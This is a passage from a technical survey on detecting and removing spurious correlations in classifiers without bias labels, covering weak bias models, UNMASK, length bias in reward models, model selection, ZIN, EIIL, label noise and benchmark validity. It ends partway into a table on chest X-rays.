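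Weak models also seem to mark many pairs that are merely hard. In nine of ten training runs, Utama and colleagues' bias model was right on 61% to 65% of MultiNLI's development pairs (the tenth run learned nothing). So at least 35% of its predictions were wrong, and by their selection rule fewer than 10% of its predictions had low confidence. If the training pairs are similar, the model is confidently wrong on at least a quarter of them, or about 98,000. Only 261 pairs contradict the strict word-overlap shortcut, and entailments with negation make up less than 1% of the training data. Some of the other misclassified pairs may contradict looser shortcuts or undescribed ones, but many are probably just difficult for a model that has seen 2,000 examples.

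The bias model had also learned more than word overlap. It was right on 56% to 59% of the pairs that a classifier based on overlap alone gets wrong.

Sanh and colleagues show that a bias model can be too capable. When they replaced TinyBERT with a network of 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the HANS pairs without entailment right, but only 3% of those with entailment, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 28%, below chance. The product of experts had trained the main model to disagree with the bias model even where the bias model was right. This would seem an excellent result if the model were tested only on the pairs without entailment, which contradict the shortcut.

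On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, even TinyBERT was a poor bias model. The main model's F1 score fell from 88.7% to 83.1% on ordinary questions. On two versions with misleading sentences added to the passage, it rose by 0.9 points on one and fell by 0.4 on the other. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had learned useful information, so removing all of it did harm. Adding the ordinary loss to the objective produced gains of 2 to 3 points on the misleading versions and reduced the drop on ordinary questions to 2.2 points.

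Debiasing can also work better when the bias model doesn't target a specific shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI with a debiasing loss that softens confident predictions, then tested them on four other datasets for the same task. A bias model built for word overlap improved accuracy on two datasets and lowered it slightly on the other two, while the automatic bias model improved it on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

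### Shortcuts as readable rules

An error set contains samples but not the reasons they are there. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead describes each shortcut as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for negation words in the second sentence. The method, also called UNMASK, works as follows.

1. Show a language model batches of training texts without labels, and have it propose surface patterns and write a rule for each.
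2. Run the rules on labelled training data. Keep those that are statistically associated with a label, and check that the association also holds on a separate part of the data.
3. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have a language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A second language model checks the answer, and the rule itself checks that the pattern is gone.
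5. Keep the rule if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

Steps 3 to 5 test whether the classifier uses the pattern, which a correlation in the data can't establish. UNMASK found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including negation in the second sentence and three kinds of word overlap. Nine passed the test for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The pattern that failed for both combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high when this pattern is present, yet neither model depended on it.

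The test can also reject patterns that belong to the task. In film reviews, UNMASK found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed. When edits removed a word but preserved the sentiment, the classifier's predictions hardly changed. A weak learner has no comparable safeguard. As the experiments with XRM on coloured digits showed, training data alone can't determine which of two predictive attributes defines the label. UNMASK gets that information from language models, which can judge whether an edited text still has the same answer. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the answer.

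The rules can then define groups for debiasing or serve as the only inputs to a bias model. With such a bias model and additional weighting, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. Utama and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues had larger losses, as one would expect if this bias model can't learn anything useful about the task. The gain on HANS is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary BERT scored only 52.4% in these experiments, about ten points lower than in the 2020 papers. The final 65.0% is also below the results in two of those papers.

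On CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten rules contained words for demographic identities, together covering all eight labelled identities except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups from these rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human group labels. Rules based on single words, filtered by the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%. But with a product of experts, a plain list of statistically associated words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK.

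UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a simple rule can describe, which excludes most differences of topic or style. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of a rule can overstate its contribution.

### Reward models and longer answers

A reward model is a language model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has chosen the better one. People often choose the longer answer, so the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, and a chatbot trained on its scores then learns to be wordy.

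In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the weak-learner idea to this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model in a product of experts with a 560-million-parameter bias model. The bias model had a higher learning rate, and its input contained noise meant to hide an answer's meaning but not its length. They discarded the bias model after training. In one experiment, the resulting chatbot's answers had an average length of 586, compared with 689 with an ordinary reward model, and human judges preferred its answers slightly more often (57%, counting ties as half).

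The bias model probably learned more than length. Shen and colleagues tested bias models of several sizes, and the models' accuracy in predicting human choices rose with size from 56.4% to 66.7%. It was always within a percentage point of the main model's accuracy. A rule based on length alone would be equally accurate at any model size. The bias model had probably learned part of what makes an answer good, the same problem Clark and colleagues had with their small models.

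Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this by giving the bias model only the answer's length. They first train a reward model in the ordinary way, then train a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. Finally, they train the reward model on human choices again, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the small one can follow changes in the bias.

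The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the human choice. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are the language models they started from.

| Reward model | All pairs | Person chose the longer answer | Person chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, debiased | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
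| Qwen2.5-7B, debiased | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The method nearly eliminates the difference for Gemma without reducing overall accuracy. However, it isn't unsupervised in the sense used here, because someone has to name the bias in advance. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes have good reasons to prefer longer answers, and the penalty can't distinguish these from the shortcut.

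Few other recent methods for large language models seem to train an auxiliary bias model. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses style-related features inside an already trained reward model, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweights the training pairs by their measured effect on benchmark losses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) may come closest. It first fine-tunes a language model normally, so that the model picks up the spurious attribute, such as a political slant in financial advice. It then identifies that attribute from the changes in the model's weights, rather than from its errors, and prevents a second fine-tuning run from increasing the model's reliance on it.

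## Choosing and trusting a model without labels for the bias

Most debiasing methods have settings to choose, such as when to stop training the amplifier or how much weight to give the presumed exceptions. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, chose the best version of every method in its comparisons this way, including methods designed to work without group labels.

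To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice on the validation data, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
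| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues had tuned it for the worst group too. Pezeshki and colleagues give a fairer comparison, in which no method uses group labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, was 63.9% for ordinary training, 58.9% for Just Train Twice and 56.9% for Learning from Failure. On Waterbirds alone, they report 71.2% for Just Train Twice and 75.0% for Learning from Failure. These figures are much higher than those of Liu and colleagues, so the size of the loss on that dataset is uncertain.

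Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that anyone with a group-labelled validation set could train on it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by retraining the last layer of an ordinary network, and got better results on Waterbirds and CelebA than Just Train Twice, which uses the same kind of labels only for tuning.

### Why a biased validation set favours the shortcut

Without group labels, people normally choose the model with the highest average validation accuracy. If the validation data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same bias. Suppose that 95% of the validation images are aligned. A model that relies on the background might classify 99% of the aligned images and 45% of the exceptions correctly, for an average of 96.3%. A model that relies on the bird might get 94% and 88%, for an average of 93.7%, so the model that relies on the background would be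 chosen.

At this ratio, a model must gain 19 points on the exceptions to offset each point it loses on aligned images. If 99.5% of the images are aligned, as in BFFHQ, even a rise from 0% to 100% on the exceptions offsets a loss of only about half a point on the others. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker regularisation and longer training, which also make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

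Early stopping has a similar problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a network's validation accuracy while it trained on Waterbirds. For part of the training, accuracy on the exceptions kept rising while accuracy on aligned images temporarily fell, and average accuracy dipped. A rule that stops training when average accuracy no longer improves could therefore stop just as the network was becoming less dependent on the background.

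### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the cost of choosing settings without group labels the price of unawareness. For a set Γ of candidate settings, it is

$$\mathrm{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma^{*})},$$

where WGA is worst-group accuracy on the test data and γ* is the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. Suppose that three settings have validation accuracies of 97%, 96% and 93%, and worst-group accuracies of 45%, 50% and 63%. Average accuracy selects the first setting, so the price is 63/45 = 1.4.

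On Waterbirds, the best setting of Just Train Twice had 1.36 times the worst-group accuracy of the setting chosen by validation accuracy. The ratio was 1.32 for Learning from Failure and 1.03 for ordinary training. The chosen setting of Just Train Twice reached 44.5%, so the best must have reached about 60%. Choosing at random would have done better on average, because the mean over all the settings tried was 49.6%. For both debiasing methods, the mean was higher than the chosen setting's accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and BAR, but not on the two datasets of digits.

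The score has limits. Its numerator is the best result on the test data, which even someone with a labelled validation set might not find. The score also depends on which settings the researchers try. A score of 1 doesn't mean a method works well, since ordinary training had a score of 1.00 on Colored MNIST with a worst-group accuracy of only 47.0%.

### Tuning with fewer labels, or none

One option is to label only a few validation images. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth was enough, but that was 993 images.

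The Waterbirds figure understates how many images usually need to be labelled, because the dataset's makers had balanced the backgrounds. If the groups have the same proportions as in the test set, 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land. In data distributed like the training set, someone would have to label about 1,100 images to find that many.

Model selection is unreliable when a group is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two minority samples, where a long search may select a model that got both right by chance. A model that correctly classifies 30% of a group has a 9% chance of getting two random members right. If twenty such models make independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%.

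Another option is to use fewer labels for the correction itself. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) fine-tunes the last layer on held-out samples where an ordinary network and an early-stopped one disagree. This method performs nearly as well as last-layer retraining with group labels, but uses no group labels and less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Users still have to choose how to obtain the second network, because the paper leaves open whether early stopping, dropout or another technique is best.

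XRM selects a model without group labels by choosing the pair of twin networks that changed the most labels. This count measures how strongly the twins rely on the attribute that is easier for them to learn, so it is a good selection criterion only if that attribute is the spurious one.

TAB has no settings of its own, so its price of unawareness is 1 by definition. Trying all the settings for Just Train Twice on Colored MNIST took 14.8 times as long as a TAB run. But TAB still needs a learning rate and a regularisation strength, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took from ordinary training tuned for average accuracy. They also used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training the final model, so the biased validation set still has some influence.

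### Two explanations for the same data

The same training data can be consistent with opposite answers about which attribute is spurious, so better tuning can't solve every case. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two ways of producing a dataset of coloured digits. The digits fall into two classes and come from two sources, such as two laboratories.

In process A, shape is the core attribute. Each label follows the shape 75% of the time, and each image then gets a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in source 1 and 90% in source 2. In process B, colour is the core attribute. Each label follows the colour 85% of the time, and the shape matches the label 80% of the time in source 1 and 70% in source 2. The table shows the expected counts for 200 images from each source.

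| Attributes that match the label | A, source 1 | A, source 2 | B, source 1 | B, source 2 | Both sources, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 120 | 135 | 136 | 119 | 255 |
| Shape only | 30 | 15 | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Colour only | 40 | 45 | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Someone who knows which source each image came from can tell the two processes apart. In process A, shape matches the label in 150 of 200 images from each source, while colour matches it in 160 images from the first source and 180 from the second. In process B, colour matches the label in 170 images from each source, while shape matches it in 160 from the first and 140 from the second. Mixing the sources gives the two datasets identical distributions.

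The choice matters when the spurious correlation changes. In Lin and colleagues' test data, the spurious attribute matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that uses shape scores 75% under process A and 10% under process B. One that uses colour scores 10% under process A and 85% under process B.

Lin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. For any such mixture of sources in which the spurious features occur together with the label, a different division into core and spurious features produces the same distribution of inputs and labels, and its core features include some that were previously spurious. Intuitively, generating the features and label in different orders can produce the same distribution. The shape could come first, then a label that depends on it and then a colour that depends on both, or the colour could come first. More data can't help, because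 the theorem already assumes that the distribution is fully known.

### What each method assumes

Despite the theorem, a method can work if it makes a correct assumption about the data. Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, XRM and the weak models used for text assume that the bias is malignant, meaning that the spurious attribute is easier to learn. Lin and colleagues note that the first model in such methods has to rely heavily or entirely on the spurious feature.

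Methods that look for a small cluster or for anomalies, such as TAB and MoDAD, also assume that exceptions are rare. In the 400 images above, colour doesn't match the label in 60, and shape doesn't match it in 100. A method that looks for the rarer exceptions would treat colour as the shortcut, which is correct for process A and wrong for process B.

ZIN, the method in Lin and colleagues' paper, instead uses side information, such as the time or place of each photograph. It uses this to divide the samples into environments, parts of the data in which the spurious correlation may differ in strength. It looks for the division that makes the classifier's current features least stable, while training the classifier to use features that stay stable. In the example, the source number would be enough. A coin toss for each image would not help, because each attribute would match the label equally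 often in both halves.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules, and try to avoid the need for side information. They assume that the spurious part's link to the label varies between environments, and that the core and spurious parts are never equally strongly linked to the label. They argue that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. However, both processes in the table meet these conditions, since colour's link to the label is at least 80% and always stronger than shape's, so the conditions don't determine which attribute is the core one. Chen and colleagues' method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to the spurious part, and other methods assume much the same of their amplifiers.

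### Environment inference as a test case

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, a method that makes the role of this assumption easy to see. EIIL starts with a fixed reference model, usually an ordinary network. It then divides the training samples into two environments, $e_1$ and $e_2$, that violate the following condition as strongly as possible:

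$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2].$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the reference model's output. The condition holds if the same output *h* goes with the same average label in both environments. To find the division, EIIL gives each sample *i* a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment *e*, and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

$$\left\|\nabla_w\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\|_{w=1}.$$

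The number *w* rescales the model's output. A large gradient means the model is overconfident or underconfident in that environment. In the last step, EIIL trains a new model with Group DRO or invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every environment.

Suppose the reference model uses only colour. The strongest division of the 400 images puts the 340 whose colour matches the label in one environment and the other 60 in the second. Shape matches the label in 255 of the 340 and 45 of the 60, which is 75% in both environments, so the new model should use shape. If the reference model uses only shape, the division is 300 to 100. Colour then matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, so the new model should use colour. In this example, EIIL always favours the attribute that the reference model ignores.

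Lin and colleagues tested several methods on data from both processes.

| Method | Shape is core (A) | Colour is core (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core attribute only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM did well in both cases, and it was the only method that knew which source each image came from.

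Creager and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied how often shape matched the label. When fewer than 10% of the labels disagreed with the shape, the ordinary reference model learned shape, so EIIL trained the new model to avoid shape and failed. With a reference model built to use only colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise.

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true groups. EIIL worked better when its reference model was not fully trained, so the user has to decide when to stop training that model. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model with validation data that contain the expected kind of shift, but this requires information about the bias. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, tuning EIIL without group labels instead of with them lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.7%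 to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA.

### Mislabelled samples

Even when the spurious attribute is easier to learn, samples can resemble exceptions for other reasons, commonly because their labels are wrong. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random, about 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", while only about 50 real waterbirds on land would keep their correct label. A model that relies on the background would misclassify both kinds of image, and Just Train Twice would repeat all of them 100 times.

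Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested this by replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. DENEB is their method. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images. Exceptions made up 1% of each synthetic dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 39.24% | 29.87% | 63.24% | 91.81% |
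| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.43% | 24.51% | 23.75% | 26.05% |
| BAR | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.67% | 62.30% |
| BFFHQ | 71.38% | 54.35% | 70.18% | 75.24% |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets, and Just Train Twice did worse on two. Tuning may have contributed to this along with noise in the training labels, because Ahn and Yun tuned every method on biased validation data with noisy labels. But in a separate test they kept the published settings and added only label noise, and both methods again fell below ordinary training as the noise increased.

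Removing wrong labels first doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and Yun ran several methods for cleaning noisy datasets, and most of them removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 mislabelled images but also many of the exceptions, which are hard to learn for a different reason.

DENEB replaces the loss with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the amplifier is. Entropy depends only on the prediction, so a wrong label can't raise it directly. Suppose the amplifier gives "landbird" a probability of 99% for a mislabelled landbird on land, and 60% for a real waterbird on land. Both images are labelled "waterbird", so their losses are 4.6 and 0.9, and the mislabelled image looks more like an exception. Their entropies are 0.06 and 0.67, so the real waterbird now looks more like one.

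*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves for a linear model with many features that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain samples than in the whole dataset. They are more common among samples with high losses. The paper adds that the method fails if the network is overconfident. An amplifier that used only the background would be 99% sure about both images in the example, and neither score could separate them. So uncertainty works only if the amplifier has also learned something about the birds, which most other methods try to prevent.

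Label noise also harms methods that have true group labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report the following worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with different shares of flipped labels.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
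| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones, which is risky when the wrong labels are concentrated in small groups. As the share of wrong labels in the two small groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land have the wrong label, so an image's closest neighbours probably often point to the wrong label.

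POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, still reached 78.3% at that level. It gives training images more weight if they resemble validation exceptions with the same class label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike a real waterbird on land, so it gets little weight. But POTER needs validation images with correct class and group labels, which unsupervised debiasing is meant to do without.

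### Rare and difficult samples

A correctly labelled sample can also be hard because its class is rare or the task is difficult. In CelebA, blond women fit the shortcut, but their share of Just Train Twice's error set was 5.4 times their share of the training data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of blond people in the data.

On MultiNLI, the error set contained about 30% of all training pairs, judging from its published recall and enrichment. Entailments with negation contradict the shortcut, but they were only 1.14 times as common in the error set as in the training data. They and neutral pairs with negation together made up about 3% of the error set. Most of the other pairs in the set were probably hard for reasons unrelated to negation.

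Giving difficult samples more weight can make a model less accurate if there is no shortcut to correct. On CUB, a bird dataset with no known bias, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 69.9% and worst-class accuracy from 16.7% to 12.2%.

It isn't always clear which case applies. Pezeshki and colleagues used XRM on CIFAR-10, which has no group labels. The held-out planes that the twins recognised tended to be against a blue sky, and the deer tended to be on green landscapes, while the misclassified images were less typical. Pezeshki and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation with background colour, but unusual photographs can be hard to classify for other reasons. A more direct test would be to change only the background and see whether the prediction changes, much as UNMASK does with patterns in text.

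## How well the methods work, and on which data

The table compares the main methods by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA and shows which of them used bias labels. Pezeshki and colleagues compiled most of the figures from their own experiments and other papers. The table also includes the recent methods NSF, CHORD and D2CP. NSF (Li and colleagues, *Let Samples Speak*) sorts samples by their position in a network's feature space. CHORD (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*) extends this to the feature spaces of several networks. D2CP (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*) extracts visual concepts with a diffusion model.

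| Method | Bias labels in training | Bias labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, higher figures | yes | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Group DRO, lower figures | yes | yes | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | no | yes, trains on them | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Ordinary training | no | yes | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure | no | yes | 78.0% | 77.2% |
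| EIIL | no | yes | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| Just Train Twice | no | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | no | yes | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| D2CP | no | yes, to choose the final version | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary training | no | no | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Learning from Failure | no | no | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| EIIL | no | no | 64.5% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | no | no | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| XRM with Group DRO | no | no | 88.1% | 89.1% |
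| Memorisation-aware training | no | no | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| NSF | no | no | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| CHORD | no | no | 93.1% | 89.1% |

Whether an unsupervised method beats supervised training often depends on which Group DRO figure it is compared with. On Waterbirds, XRM's 88.1% is above the 86.5% that Pezeshki and colleagues report for Group DRO, but below the 91.4% reported in the Just Train Twice paper. Zhao and colleagues list Group DRO at the lower figure, 86.5%, and Just Train Twice at 86.7%, the result from its original paper. In their comparison, Just Train Twice therefore seems to do slightly better than training with full group labels, whereas the original paper had Group DRO ahead by almost five points.

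Papers also differ on which methods they count as using validation labels. The comparison in *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting as not using them, while Pezeshki and colleagues and the later CHORD paper list both as using them. This matters because Just Train Twice loses 15 points on Waterbirds without those labels.

The baseline for ordinary training varies even more. Pezeshki and colleagues report 61%, 62% and 66.4% for Waterbirds in different parts of one paper, and quote 72.6% from earlier work. In the experiments described earlier, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got 44.9% and Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5%. XRM's 88.1% is 27 points above a baseline of 61% but less than 3 points above a baseline of 85.5%.

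### Why the baselines differ

Tuning is one cause, but its effect depends on the dataset. When Pezeshki and colleagues used group labels to tune ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.0% on CivilComments but stayed at 66.4% on Waterbirds. The range of settings researchers try also matters, as does the strength of regularisation, which greatly affected Group DRO in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

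The network and its pretraining also change the baseline. In the CHORD experiments, replacing a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a larger network of a different type, raised ordinary training from 72.6% to 79.0% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 47.2% to 39.7% on CelebA. Zhao and colleagues also use ViT-B/16, but their CelebA baseline is 67.4%. They keep the pretrained network frozen and train only about 0.1% of its parameters, which may preserve more useful features. D2CP's 91.8% on CelebA is 24 points above the 67.4% baseline, but 45 points above the 47.2% that many papers quote for a ResNet-50.

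None of these papers attributes the spread in Waterbirds scores to different versions of the dataset, but versions do matter on other datasets. For example, Group DRO scores 10.1% on Pezeshki and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, where the human group labels don't record colour, and 88.3% on Zhao and colleagues' version.

CivilComments may have a similar problem. The CHORD paper lists Group DRO at 69.9%, while *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports 80.4% on a coarser version of the dataset, in which the spurious attribute is the mention of any sensitive identity. CHORD's score of 80.5% either beats Group DRO by more than ten points or roughly matches it, depending on which figure is comparable.

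### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Testing methods in a common set-up removes some of these differences. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, evaluated 22 methods with the same procedure and used group labels to select the models. The best results were 87.0% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA. Group DRO was one of the methods, so it scored at most 87.0% on Waterbirds in this set-up, compared with the 91.4% that other papers quote.

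The methods ranked differently on different benchmarks. In earlier results that Bell and colleagues analysed, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another photograph collection. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that are difficult for similar reasons should rank methods similarly. To compare the reasons, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

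$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

*K* is high when giving small groups more weight in training makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. The shortcut therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++, which may explain why methods rank so differently on it than on Waterbirds.

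MultiNLI doesn't meet the third requirement, so a gain on it is weak evidence that a method removes shortcuts in general. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method based on results from the benchmark whose *K* is closest to that of the user's data. But calculating *K* requires group labels, so this doesn't help when the spurious attribute is unknown.

### Weaker and sparser biases

Most benchmarks contain a deliberately added bias that nearly every sample follows. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares them with two datasets whose biases were not added on purpose. COCO is a large collection of photographs in which men appear with skateboards more often than women do. COMPAS contains scores for the risk that convicted people will reoffend, which are correlated with race.

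Kuang and colleagues describe a bias by its magnitude and its prevalence. The magnitude for a value *a* of the spurious attribute is the difference between the overall distribution of labels and their distribution among samples with that value:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y\mid a)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. Prevalence is the share of samples whose value exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude. Kuang and colleagues call the other samples bias-neutral because the spurious attribute neither supports nor contradicts their labels.

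In Waterbirds, the bias magnitude is about 0.43 for land backgrounds and 0.96 for water. With a threshold of 0.1, every image has a biased background, so the prevalence is 1. At the same threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS.

They also argue that one should expect low prevalence when features and labels are rare. Suppose a medical device appears in 2% of X-rays, 2% of all X-rays show a certain disease, and 90% of those with the device show it. The bias magnitude is 2.2 for images with the device but only 0.03 for those without it. The device is a strong shortcut, yet 98% of the images are bias-neutral. For both values of a two-valued attribute to be strongly biased, they have to be about as common as the two labels, and neither can be very rare. Benchmark designers arrange these conditions, but real data often don't meet them.

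Bias-neutral samples cause trouble for an amplifier because they are the majority and only the core attribute helps to classify them. The amplifier therefore learns that attribute and gives these samples a low loss. Learning from Failure then gives them less weight when training the target model, although they are the best examples for learning the task without the shortcut.

To test this, Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different kinds of bias. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test data.

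| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With BiasEnsemble | With DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, none | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| Colored MNIST, weak and sparse | 91.7% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| Colored MNIST, strong but sparse | 89.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST, strong and pervasive | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, none | 67.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 57.3% |
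| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak and sparse | 64.3% | 55.4% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong but sparse | 65.1% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong and pervasive | 35.4% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 41.5% |

Learning from Failure beat ordinary training only when the bias was strong and pervasive, as in the usual benchmarks. In the other six settings it lowered accuracy by 9 to 27 points.

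Kuang and colleagues' remedy, DiD (Debias in Destruction), hides the core attribute from the amplifier. It cuts images into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shapes of objects but preserves colours and textures. For text, it shuffles the words. This prevents most of the harm, but unless the bias is strong and pervasive, average accuracy is still slightly below that of ordinary training on Colored MNIST and up to 11 points below it on Corrupted CIFAR-10. DiD also requires knowing what kind of feature defines the label, since shuffling patches wouldn't suit a task in which texture is the core attribute.

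Results on real data are more mixed than these tests suggest. The weak and sparse biases in the table are also synthetic, and two datasets are a small sample of real data. Compared with ordinary training, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, neither of which was built around a planted bias. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%. Adding DiD improved all three results, but accuracy on MultiNLI remained just below that of ordinary training.

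### Medical images

CheXpert contains more than 200,000 chest X-rays. In the NSF and CHORD papers, ordinary training reached only 31.2% on the dataset's worst group.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.2% | 89.8% |
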